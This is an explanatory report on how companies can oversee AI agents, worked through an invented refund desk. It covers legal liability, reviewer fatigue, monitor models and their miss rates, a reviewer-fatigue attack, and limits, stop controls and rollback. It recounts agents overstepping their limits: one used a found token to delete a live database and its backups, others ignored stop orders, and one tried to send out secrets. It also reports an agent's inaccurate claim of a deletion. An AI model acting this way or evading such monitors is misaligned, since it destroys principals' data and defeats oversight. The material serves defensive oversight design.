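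An agent running a refund desk is probably not high-risk under the Act, because handling ordinary customer complaints is not among the listed purposes. If the shop used the same agent to decide which customers could pay in instalments, that might count as assessing their creditworthiness, which is on the list. A new use can therefore bring new legal duties even if the software stays the same.

### Who answers for a delegated decision

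An AI agent can't pay damages, so an injured customer will usually seek them from the company that uses it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the website, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

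Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

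British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided the case, handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, while the hypothetical refund agent moves money. Still, it would be odd to hold a company responsible for what its software told a customer but not for what the software did to the customer's account.

If a fault in the model caused the invented agent to close the wrong accounts, the shop might recover some of its loss from the vendor, depending on their contract. Customers can still bring claims against the shop, and under the GDPR the shop remains responsible for how it uses their data. Before delegating account closures, the shop should therefore read the vendor's limits on liability and include any loss it could not recover in its estimate of what an error would cost.

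## Making human review catch errors

Wherever the shop requires approval, reviewers need enough time to check each decision properly. Thirty seconds per refund is barely enough to open the photographs. Even at that pace, checking all 600 refunds that the hypothetical agent handles in an hour would take five hours, so the shop would need five full-time reviewers working without breaks.

The shop could instead use a filter, such as a set of rules or a second model, to pick out the most doubtful tenth of the refunds for review. Suppose this tenth contains 80% of the errors. Suppose also that hurried reviewers who check every refund catch 40% of the errors, while reviewers who check only the doubtful refunds catch 90% of the errors among them. All three rates are invented.

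| Invented hour: 600 refunds, 6 of them wrong | Review everything | Review the most doubtful tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds reviewed | 600 | 60 |
| Wrong refunds among them | 6 | 4.8 |
| Wrong refunds caught | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Share of all errors caught | 40% | 72% |
| Money still wrongly paid | $288 | $134 |

Reviewing a tenth of the refunds catches far more errors than reviewing all of them, and at the same pace it takes only half an hour of work. If the shop kept all five reviewers, they could spend five minutes on each refund. But if the tenth that the filter marked as doubtful contained less than about 44% of the errors, reviewing every refund would catch more. Reviewing a random tenth would catch only 9% of the errors.

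### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer instead of observing one. He labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files, as safe, in need of approval, or unacceptable. Simple rules or a language model then gave each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen threshold went to a simulated reviewer, who became less reliable with each review:

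r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when the reviewer sees everything |
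|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the software escalates too few actions, it misses dangerous ones, and if it escalates too many, the reviewer tires, so the safest share lies in between. Turan acknowledges that this follows from assuming a reviewer who tires. The shares of 64% to 72% are also no guide for a refund desk, because two-thirds of the actions in his study were dangerous, compared with 1% of the invented refunds, and he chose many of his actions because they were hard to judge.

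The simulation also suggests that an attacker could tire the reviewer with many harmless requests, then slip in a harmful one. When the software escalated 88% of harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless requests. When it escalated 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had sent about 100. At the refund desk, a fraudster might send dozens of borderline claims before the fraudulent one, so the shop should watch for sudden increases in escalated claims.

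### How people check an agent's work

Turan's reviewer never makes a mistake while fresh, but real people make many. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent flaw, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

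Participants fixed the silent flaw in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They left it in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager therefore can't tell from a reviewer's stated confidence whether the reviewer has missed something.

Most participants did try to check the code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and the flawed code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers recorded how far participants got in each task:

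| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two flaws without a targeted check. The biggest drop is between checking something and checking the right thing. At the refund desk, rereading the agent's letter for mistakes is a general check, while comparing the delivery date with the courier's record is a targeted one. The shop should give reviewers a short list of targeted checks for each type of claim.

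Skill at the underlying job also mattered. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that the shop should choose reviewers who are good at deciding refunds, even if they have never used an agent.

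The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, which participants did after seeing their results. Feedback may have helped, but so may practice, and one participant reported suspecting a trap after seeing the results. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a flaw, so participants had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one wrong refund in a hundred. But they had little to lose by missing a flaw, and some said they would check more carefully when it mattered.

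Reviewers of a longer job often have to rely on the agent's record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses websites. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

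The researchers then tried three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is weak. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked sensible.

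In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and tested it against the original. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. They caught errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they missed one, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. A better display may therefore save time without making approval safer.

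### Approving by habit

Neither study tested people who approve requests all day. Such reviewers may suffer from automation bias and also from approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Rest may help with fatigue, but a rested reviewer can still trust the machine too much.

Anthropic has published the most data on this, from its coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A perfect reviewer at the invented refund desk would approve 99% of refunds, because 99% are correct. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them requests they should refuse.

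Anthropic tested whether people reviewing permission requests would catch a dangerous one. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

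The decline is consistent with fatigue, though people who sit through 50 requests may differ from those who don't. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Employees may do better, since the testers were working in a test environment and had no projects of their own to protect. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing manual approval with its own product. The study still gives employers good reason not to assume that a reviewer catches most errors.

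Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that as developers repeatedly reviewed code written by agents, their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's agent Copilot and by 3.8 points for another agent, Devin. It hardly changed for two other agents, which had few repeat reviewers. Among developers who had reviewed several agents, the rate rose by about 9 to 10 points for each agent. This is consistent with a change in the reviewers, but the agents could also have improved.

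Many people avoid having to approve requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the user saw a request that didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the file could contain any code.

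People who stop approving each action may still watch the agent and interrupt it, as experienced Claude Code users do more often than newcomers. Anthropic found that people made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how many errors people catch. Oversight also seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with only 67% in complex ones.

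### Does overseeing agents erode skill?

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine part of a job, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when the machine fails. The machine often fails on the hardest cases, which the operator is then least prepared to handle.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who delegates work gets less practice at looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and noticing when something is unusual, which are the skills a reviewer needs. People who learn a job while using an agent may never develop these skills. At the invented refund desk, a clerk who sees only doubtful claims could forget what an ordinary claim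 looks like, and a new clerk might never learn.

They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. Developers often train or evaluate agents using people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make errors even harder to notice.

One of the three objections the paper considers is that the effects are small and people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge search results after the engine returns them, but have to follow an agent's actions as they happen. They also cite people's accounts of struggling to stay attentive, and doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

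One argument against relying on better explanations and logs to solve the problem is that reviewers rarely study explanations in detail and may trust a wrong one. These tools can help, but they can't shorten a reviewer's shift or replace missing expertise. Grunde-McLaughlin's third study supports this argument, since a clearer display made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

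The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make agents reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if the people giving the feedback aren't paying attention.

Overseeing agents could plausibly cause a lasting loss of skill, but the evidence is still thin. Much of it comes from older forms of automation, self-reports, and research on other uses of AI, such as a study of brain activity during essay writing. One of 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described their own coding skills as "getting rusty". In the researchers' main experiment, however, participants caught more flaws in the second round. The experiment covered only a single session, but it suggests that reviewers can improve when they learn what they missed.

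Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. The invented shop could have each reviewer decide claims alone for four hours a week, or 48 claims at 12 an hour. These new human decisions could also be used to test the agent, so the exercise would be useful even if the loss of skill turned out to be small.

### Fewer and better-chosen requests

If reviewers' attention is limited, asking for it less often should help them catch errors. Turan's simulation supports this only under its own assumptions. The decline in Anthropic's study suggests that fewer requests would help real reviewers too, but perhaps not by much, since testers caught only about 17% even when they had seen few requests.

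The kind of request people review may matter more than the number of requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. People may read plans more carefully, or they may disagree with plans more often. These figures don't measure whether people catch more errors when they review plans.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work, then showing the reviewer all the changes together. In the invented recall, a reviewer could see the 80 refunds in one list and notice that six are for toasters. This works only if the agent hasn't yet sent the money. Mitchell and colleagues report no test of this proposal with agents.

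The agent can also ask for help itself. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments. An agent can't report an error it hasn't noticed, so the shop also needs other triggers for human review. In a study of failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that agents often ignored evidence against a mistaken belief. The shop could escalate any claim where two records conflict, such as when the order file and the courier's website show different delivery dates.

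### A second model as reviewer

A model can check an agent's actions without getting tired. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic released it to all users in July 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and began making it the default the following month.

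In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), and its block rate did not decline in longer sessions. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only six of those it allowed. Asking these testers to check whatever auto mode allowed would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic had earlier tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Auto mode also mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of important systems.

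Auto mode's record in ordinary use is encouraging but less certain. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026), an independent test of automated reviewers on coding tasks in which the agent could do harm, found a serious weakness in reviewers that judge actions from text alone. With no reviewer, 19.7% of the tasks in one collection ended in harm. Five such reviewers reduced this only to between 14.8% and 18.8%. In one task they missed, the agent ran a script that seemed to check the project's software but also read a file of secrets and tried to send it out.

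The paper's system, CAPER, gives the reviewing model a report of the effects observed when the command runs, which reduced harm to 6.7%. On a second collection of tasks, Claude Code's auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous ones, and replacing its reviewer with CAPER cut this to 6.9%. CAPER blocked only 1.0% of matching safe tasks, so the drop in harm did not come simply from refusing more.

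The two sets of results are compatible, because Anthropic's testers and auto mode both reviewed clearly dangerous commands, while many of the commands in the second test looked harmless. A bad refund can look harmless too. A second model may catch an $800 refund for an $80 kettle but miss a fraud that depends on a false delivery date, especially if it reads the same order file as the agent.

The invented shop could use such a model as the filter. Suppose it caught 83% of errors and blocked 0.4% of correct refunds, the same rates as auto mode in Anthropic's earlier test. In an hour, it would stop about five of the six wrong refunds and two or three correct ones. One person could then spend eight minutes reviewing each stopped refund. Rates from coding may not carry over to refunds, so the shop would have to measure its own.

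### Evidence with each request

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes between reviewing the code an agent writes and approving the actions it takes while working, whose effects may never appear in the code. At the refund desk, a polite and accurate letter doesn't show whether the agent has sent the money to the right account. The paper also cites research showing that people can see a permission request without understanding it.

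CAPER's results show that a model judges requests better when it sees a report of their effects, but not whether the same report would help people. Grunde-McLaughlin's third study is a reason for caution. Its annotations followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface marked it as met, and reviewers may have trusted the mark.

The shop should therefore show the reviewer evidence that doesn't come from the agent. The reviewer could see the courier's delivery record, the customer's photographs and the current policy instead of a summary saying the claim is within the policy. The screen should also list what the agent couldn't find and what it assumed, because participants in all three of Grunde-McLaughlin's studies had trouble with hidden assumptions.

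Hiding the agent's reasoning from reviewers at first may also help. Anthropic found that its reviewing model did worse on the 52 real cases when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that human reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. They cite earlier experiments in which such steps reduced overreliance on AI advice, though people tended to like the systems less.

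Deciding a claim independently takes longer than pressing a button. If a clerk needs five minutes to decide each claim from scratch, the 60 doubtful refunds take five hours, as long as glancing at all 600. The shop could reserve independent decisions for the largest refunds, or for a random few in each shift.

### Planted errors and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's study shows that planted errors can reveal inattention, but it is less clear whether they also keep people alert.

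In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed the silent flaw in 12 of 24 tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If the effect is real, seeing an error makes people more careful only briefly, so the shop would have to plant errors often. Only six people contributed to the second figure, though, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

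Planting errors also has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. A reviewer who loses a bonus for each planted error they miss may start refusing good claims. The shop should tell staff that it plants errors, without saying when, and use the results to improve the work rather than to punish people.

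There is even less direct evidence that rotation, regular breaks and shared shifts help. The decline during Anthropic's sessions suggests that shorter review sessions might help, but Anthropic didn't test whether attention recovers after a break. The shop could test this by having reviewers switch to answering customers after every 40 claims in some weeks but not others. Breaks take little staff time, so weak evidence may be enough to justify them.

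Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approval and that employers drop targets that discourage careful checking. If the shop paid reviewers for each claim they cleared, they would lose money by taking the time to open the photographs.

### Measuring a reviewer's real catch rate

The shop can measure its reviewers' catch rate in the following way:

1. Collect past refunds that the shop knows were wrong, and change the names and dates so that nobody recognises them.
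2. Mix them with live claims at random times throughout the shift, and make sure that approving one can't send any money.
3. Put them in before the filter, so that the test also shows how many errors reach a reviewer.
4. Add some past refunds that look suspicious but were correct, and count how many the reviewers refuse.
5. Divide the number of planted errors the reviewers catch by the number they saw.

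Suppose the filter sends 80 of 100 planted errors to the reviewers, who catch 32. The reviewers catch 40% of the errors they see, and the filter and reviewers together catch 32% of all the planted errors. If the shop knew only the 32% figure, it might buy a better filter when the main problem was the reviewing.

Twenty planted errors, like the 20 frauds in the replay test, are too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 40 of 100, their true catch rate probably lies between 31% and 50%. With one planted error an hour among 60 doubtful refunds, 100 errors would take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Planting an error in every third claim would speed up the test but could bias the result, because people who see many errors may start looking harder.

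The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong amounts and 30% of misread photographs. If the shop plants equal numbers of each, it will measure a catch rate of 60%. But if four out of five real errors are misread photographs, the real rate is 42%. The shop should measure each type separately and weight the results by how often that type occurs in real work. It should also compare catch rates at the start and end of shifts, since an average may not show a late decline.

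Planted errors can test only for mistakes the shop already knows about. To look for others, a second reviewer can independently decide a random sample of the claims the first reviewer has handled. If the second reviewer finds 30 errors and the first had caught 20 of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 67%. This estimate will be too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, such as accepting a convincing fake photograph, so the shop should also check some claims with the courier or the customer.

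Signals that are easier to collect can show when to look more closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although the longer time included the repair. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they succeeded, but their confidence was almost the same either way. Eye movements and heart rate weren't reliable signals. If a reviewer's time per claim falls while the claims stay as difficult as before, the shop should run another test.

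If the manager catches only 40% of errors, the invented shop's hourly check of 20 random refunds has about a 44% chance of revealing the misread rule in the first sample, instead of 96%. If approvers of large refunds do no better, the refund size at which approval breaks even rises from about $286 to $500. Unless the shop can improve the review, it would be cheaper for the shop to let the agent pay refunds between those amounts and to check a sample afterwards.

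## Limiting, stopping and undoing what an agent does

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings and customers. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, which hosts other companies' software. Most of what is known comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

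Crane's agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. To do so it needed a token, a string of characters that lets software use a service on someone's behalf, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in the account. The agent sent Railway a single command, which deleted the live database and its backups within nine seconds.

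| What happened | Limit that would have helped |
|---|---|
| The agent met a login error and chose its own fix | Software that pauses the run after a failed login and alerts a person |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox (a closed-off workspace) containing only the files for its task |
| The token for web addresses could also delete databases | A token that permits only changes to web addresses |
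| An agent working on a test reached the live system | Separate accounts for testing and live work |
| One command was enough | Confirmation by a person, through a channel the agent can't use |
| Railway deleted the volume immediately | A delay before permanent deletion |
| The backups were in the same volume | A copy in another account |

The last limit would only have reduced the loss, but any of the others could have prevented it.

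Crane wrote his post while the data was still missing and after contacting lawyers, so he had reasons to stress Railway's failings. Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the main events for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the company has since recovered the database and keeps off-site "disaster backups" for all customers. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April confirmation of the recovery. Reports such as Techzine's, that recent data could not be fully recovered, are therefore out of date. The three days without the data still did harm. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

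When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given. This answer is the "confession" in his title. Like any explanation an agent prints, it isn't evidence of the agent's real reasons. The answer quotes a rule against destructive commands, which Crane says is consistent with the agent's instructions. But the rule covers commands in Git, a program for tracking versions of code, and doesn't mention databases. A better-worded rule might not have been enough, because agents sometimes break explicit rules too.

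### Narrow permissions and separate environments

A permission limits an agent when the system that receives the agent's requests refuses any that the permission doesn't cover. Crane complains that Railway's tokens had no such limits. Abdelwahab replies that a narrower token was available, but that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment.

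Both may be partly right. These three kinds of token differ in how much of an account they cover. Abdelwahab mentions permissions for particular actions only for a fourth kind of access, meant for outside apps. A token for the live project might therefore have protected Crane's other projects but still let the agent delete the live database.

The invented refund desk also needs limits on what its agent can do. It could give the agent one token that only reads orders and another that only sends refunds of up to $200 to the card that paid for the order. The payment service would then refuse a $5,000 refund or a transfer to a new account, however the agent interpreted its instructions. These limits would also block some legitimate refunds, such as those to customers who have changed cards. If 2% of customers have done so, staff would have to handle 12 claims an hour, which at ten minutes each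 would take two hours of staff time for every hour of claims.

Permissions can also depend on what the agent has already done. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an agent. One rule depended only on whether a tool reads or writes. Another also required approval if the agent had read data and was about to use a tool that could send data out, including one that fetches web pages. Of the 29 attacks in which the researchers could identify the harmful action, the first rule would have paused 18 and the second all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule led to only nine more approval requests than the first, 1,904 instead of 1,895.

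The whole improvement came from treating a web request as a possible leak. Nobody reran the agents to see what they would have done after a pause. Both rules also produced about 1.6 questions per harmless run. At the refund desk, that would be far more questions per claim than anyone could answer carefully.

A separate test environment lets an agent make mistakes on copies. The shop could build a test desk with made-up customers and a payment account that moves no money. PocketOS had a test environment too, but the separation failed because the agent could reach a token for the live system. The shop should keep live tokens off any machine where the test agent runs. It also has to pay for and maintain two systems. A copy that is too small or out of date will miss problems, as Summer Yue's test inbox did.

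### Delayed and two-step deletion

Delayed deletion, often called soft deletion, hides data at first and permanently removes it only after a set time. Railway already gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their minds. The agent used the API, the interface for software, where deletion was immediate. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, reports that the 48-hour delay now covers the API too, and Abdelwahab says the company now also delays deleting backups.

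A delay on one way of destroying data doesn't protect against the others. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a later guide, warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A reply in *Production Data Loss* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, says that the owner of a deleted volume gets an email with a link to restore it, and suggests that the owner of a wiped volume doesn't. The shop should list every command that can destroy its order records, including commands that wipe or overwrite them, and try each one on a test copy.

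The delay also has to be longer than people take to notice a wrong deletion. If the agent deletes the orders at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. A week would be safer, but the shop would pay for a week's extra storage. Data it wanted to remove, such as a file of customers' addresses saved by mistake, would also stay for a week unless a manager could delete it sooner.

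In two-step deletion, one party requests the deletion and another confirms it. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name, or confirm by text message or email. An agent can type a name as easily as a person can, and may have access to the email account, so a message to a manager's phone is the better choice. Confirming takes little time if deletions are rare, but if the manager gets thirty messages a day, approval fatigue will make the second step much less effective.

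Railway also lets users collect changes in a list and apply them together, and its own agent must add destructive changes to that list. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026), a user reports that this agent said it had erased a volume. Railway's support bot replied that the user's screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", meaning it had never happened. If the bot was right, the list protected the data and the agent's report was wrong.

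Backups help when the other limits fail, provided the agent can't reach them. Railway's guide says that only copies exported off-site survive the deletion of a volume or project. It suggests putting them in a separate storage area at Railway or with another provider. Using another provider is safer, because a token like Crane's might give access to everything at Railway. At the guide's price of $0.015 per gigabyte a month, storing 28 daily copies of 100 gigabytes each would cost only $42 a month.

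The guide also recommends practising a restore and recording how long it took and how old the copy was. If the shop copies its database at 3 a.m. and loses the database at 5 p.m., it loses 14 hours of orders. Railway now also offers point-in-time recovery, which records changes continuously and can restore a database to any moment in roughly the last four weeks.

### Caps on spending and speed

A cap limits how much an agent can do before someone checks its work. The invented agent normally pays out $48,000 an hour. Suppose the payment service caps the agent's payments at $60,000 an hour, and a fault makes the agent pay ten times as fast as usual. The payments would stop after seven and a half minutes instead of reaching $480,000 in an hour.

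The same cap doesn't help with the misread rule, because the agent keeps paying at its usual rate and the total looks normal. A cap limits how much can be lost but doesn't separate good payments from bad ones. The payment system itself must also enforce the cap. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on the account where its losses built up, but its program kept trading.

An hourly cap delays customers most on busy days. If claims double after a holiday, the agent reaches the $60,000 cap after about 37 minutes, and customers wait for the rest of the hour unless a manager raises it. The shop could set the hourly cap higher and rely more on its monthly limit for each customer, which busy days hardly affect.

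Some commands need a cap on the number of files or records they change. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-up command that deleted a large number of files inside a folder the agent was allowed to change. A sandbox could have permitted this, because the command never left the folder. The paper's system counted the deletions before making them permanent and cancelled them all because they exceeded its limit. At the refund desk, the order database could refuse any command from the agent that would change more than one customer's records.

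### An automatic pause at the refund desk

Someone has to check a sample of payments to catch wrong ones that look normal. In the invented shop's hourly check, software picks 20 random refunds from the payment company's records for an employee to review. The software can switch off payments as soon as the employee marks a third refund as wrong, without waiting for a manager.

If a share w of all refunds is wrong, the chance of a pause is

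P(pause) = 1 − [(1 − w)²⁰ + 20w(1 − w)¹⁹ + 190w²(1 − w)¹⁸]

The three terms in brackets are the chances of finding no errors, one error and two errors.

Suppose each check takes a minute. If 30% of refunds are wrong, the employee finds the third error after about ten checks, so payments stop roughly an hour and ten minutes after the misreading began. The shop loses about $16,800 instead of $60,000. If the agent misreads a rule once every 500 hours, stopping early saves an average of about $86 per hour of work, while the employee's 20 minutes cost $10.

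| Wrong refunds needed for a pause | Pauses on the first sample if 30% are wrong | Average time to a pause if 3% are wrong | Time between false pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 8 hours | 59 hours |
| 3 | 96% | 48 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 4 | 89% | 375 hours | 23,000 hours |

A threshold of three errors works well for large misreadings, but it is too slow to catch one that spoils an extra 2% of refunds and costs $960 an hour. Pausing at two errors would end that misreading about 39 hours sooner and save about $38,000. It would also cause more false pauses. At $150 for an hour's pause, these would cost about $2.50 per hour of work instead of $0.15. The lower threshold is therefore worth it if such a misreading happens at least once in about 16,000 hours, or eight years at 2,000 hours a year. However, staff who see a false pause every week or two may start pressing "restart" without looking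 for the cause.

These figures assume that the employee recognises every wrong refund, but reviewers often catch far fewer. The sample also contains only claims the agent paid, so the shop needs a second sample to find valid claims the agent refused.

The agent shouldn't choose the sample, report its own error rate or be able to restart itself. While the agent is paused, new claims should wait in a queue, and a manager should release them only once someone has found and fixed the cause.

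### A stop control that doesn't depend on the agent

Summer Yue sent her agent messages telling it to stop, but it kept running until she killed its processes. Crane mentions a similar case from December 2025, in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and it acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. He says a member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the software meant to enforce the restriction.

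The hypothetical shop can put its stop control in the payment service. Before each payment, the service checks a setting that only staff can change. If the setting is off, the service blocks the payment, even if the agent keeps issuing commands. Since the agent pays one refund every six seconds, at most one or two more would go out after someone turns the setting off.

Cancelling the agent's token has much the same effect, if the agent has no other token. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task, so cancelling its assigned tokens would not have stopped the deletion. Shutting an agent down completely should therefore also include ending its processes on every machine and cutting off their network access. If the agent has started other agents, they have to be stopped too.

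Any employee should be able to stop the agent, from a phone if necessary, but only a manager should be able to restart it. This will cause some needless stops, but they cost little compared with an hour of misreading. The shop should also test the stop button once a month during working hours to check that it still works after software changes. At $150 an hour, a five-minute test costs $12.50.

Even a good stop control couldn't have saved the PocketOS database, because a single command was enough to do the damage. For actions like that, the shop needs limits that apply before the command takes effect, or a way to undo it.

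### Restoring a system's own state

Rollback means returning a system to a saved earlier state. According to Waghmare and Sufi, the restoration is exact only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. They sort actions into five classes on this basis.

| Class | What it takes to undo the action | Invented example |
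|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading an order |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved state that no outsider has seen changed | Editing an internal note |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ordering a replacement kettle, which the shop can cancel for $5 |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Paying a wrong refund |
| Irreversible | Nothing can undo it | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger |

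People can disagree about a tool's class. When Sufi rated 148 tools with the help of an AI system, his ratings matched the project's draft labels for only 75. The researchers don't treat this as a measure of accuracy, but the disagreement is a reason to test whether an undo command works before relying on the label.

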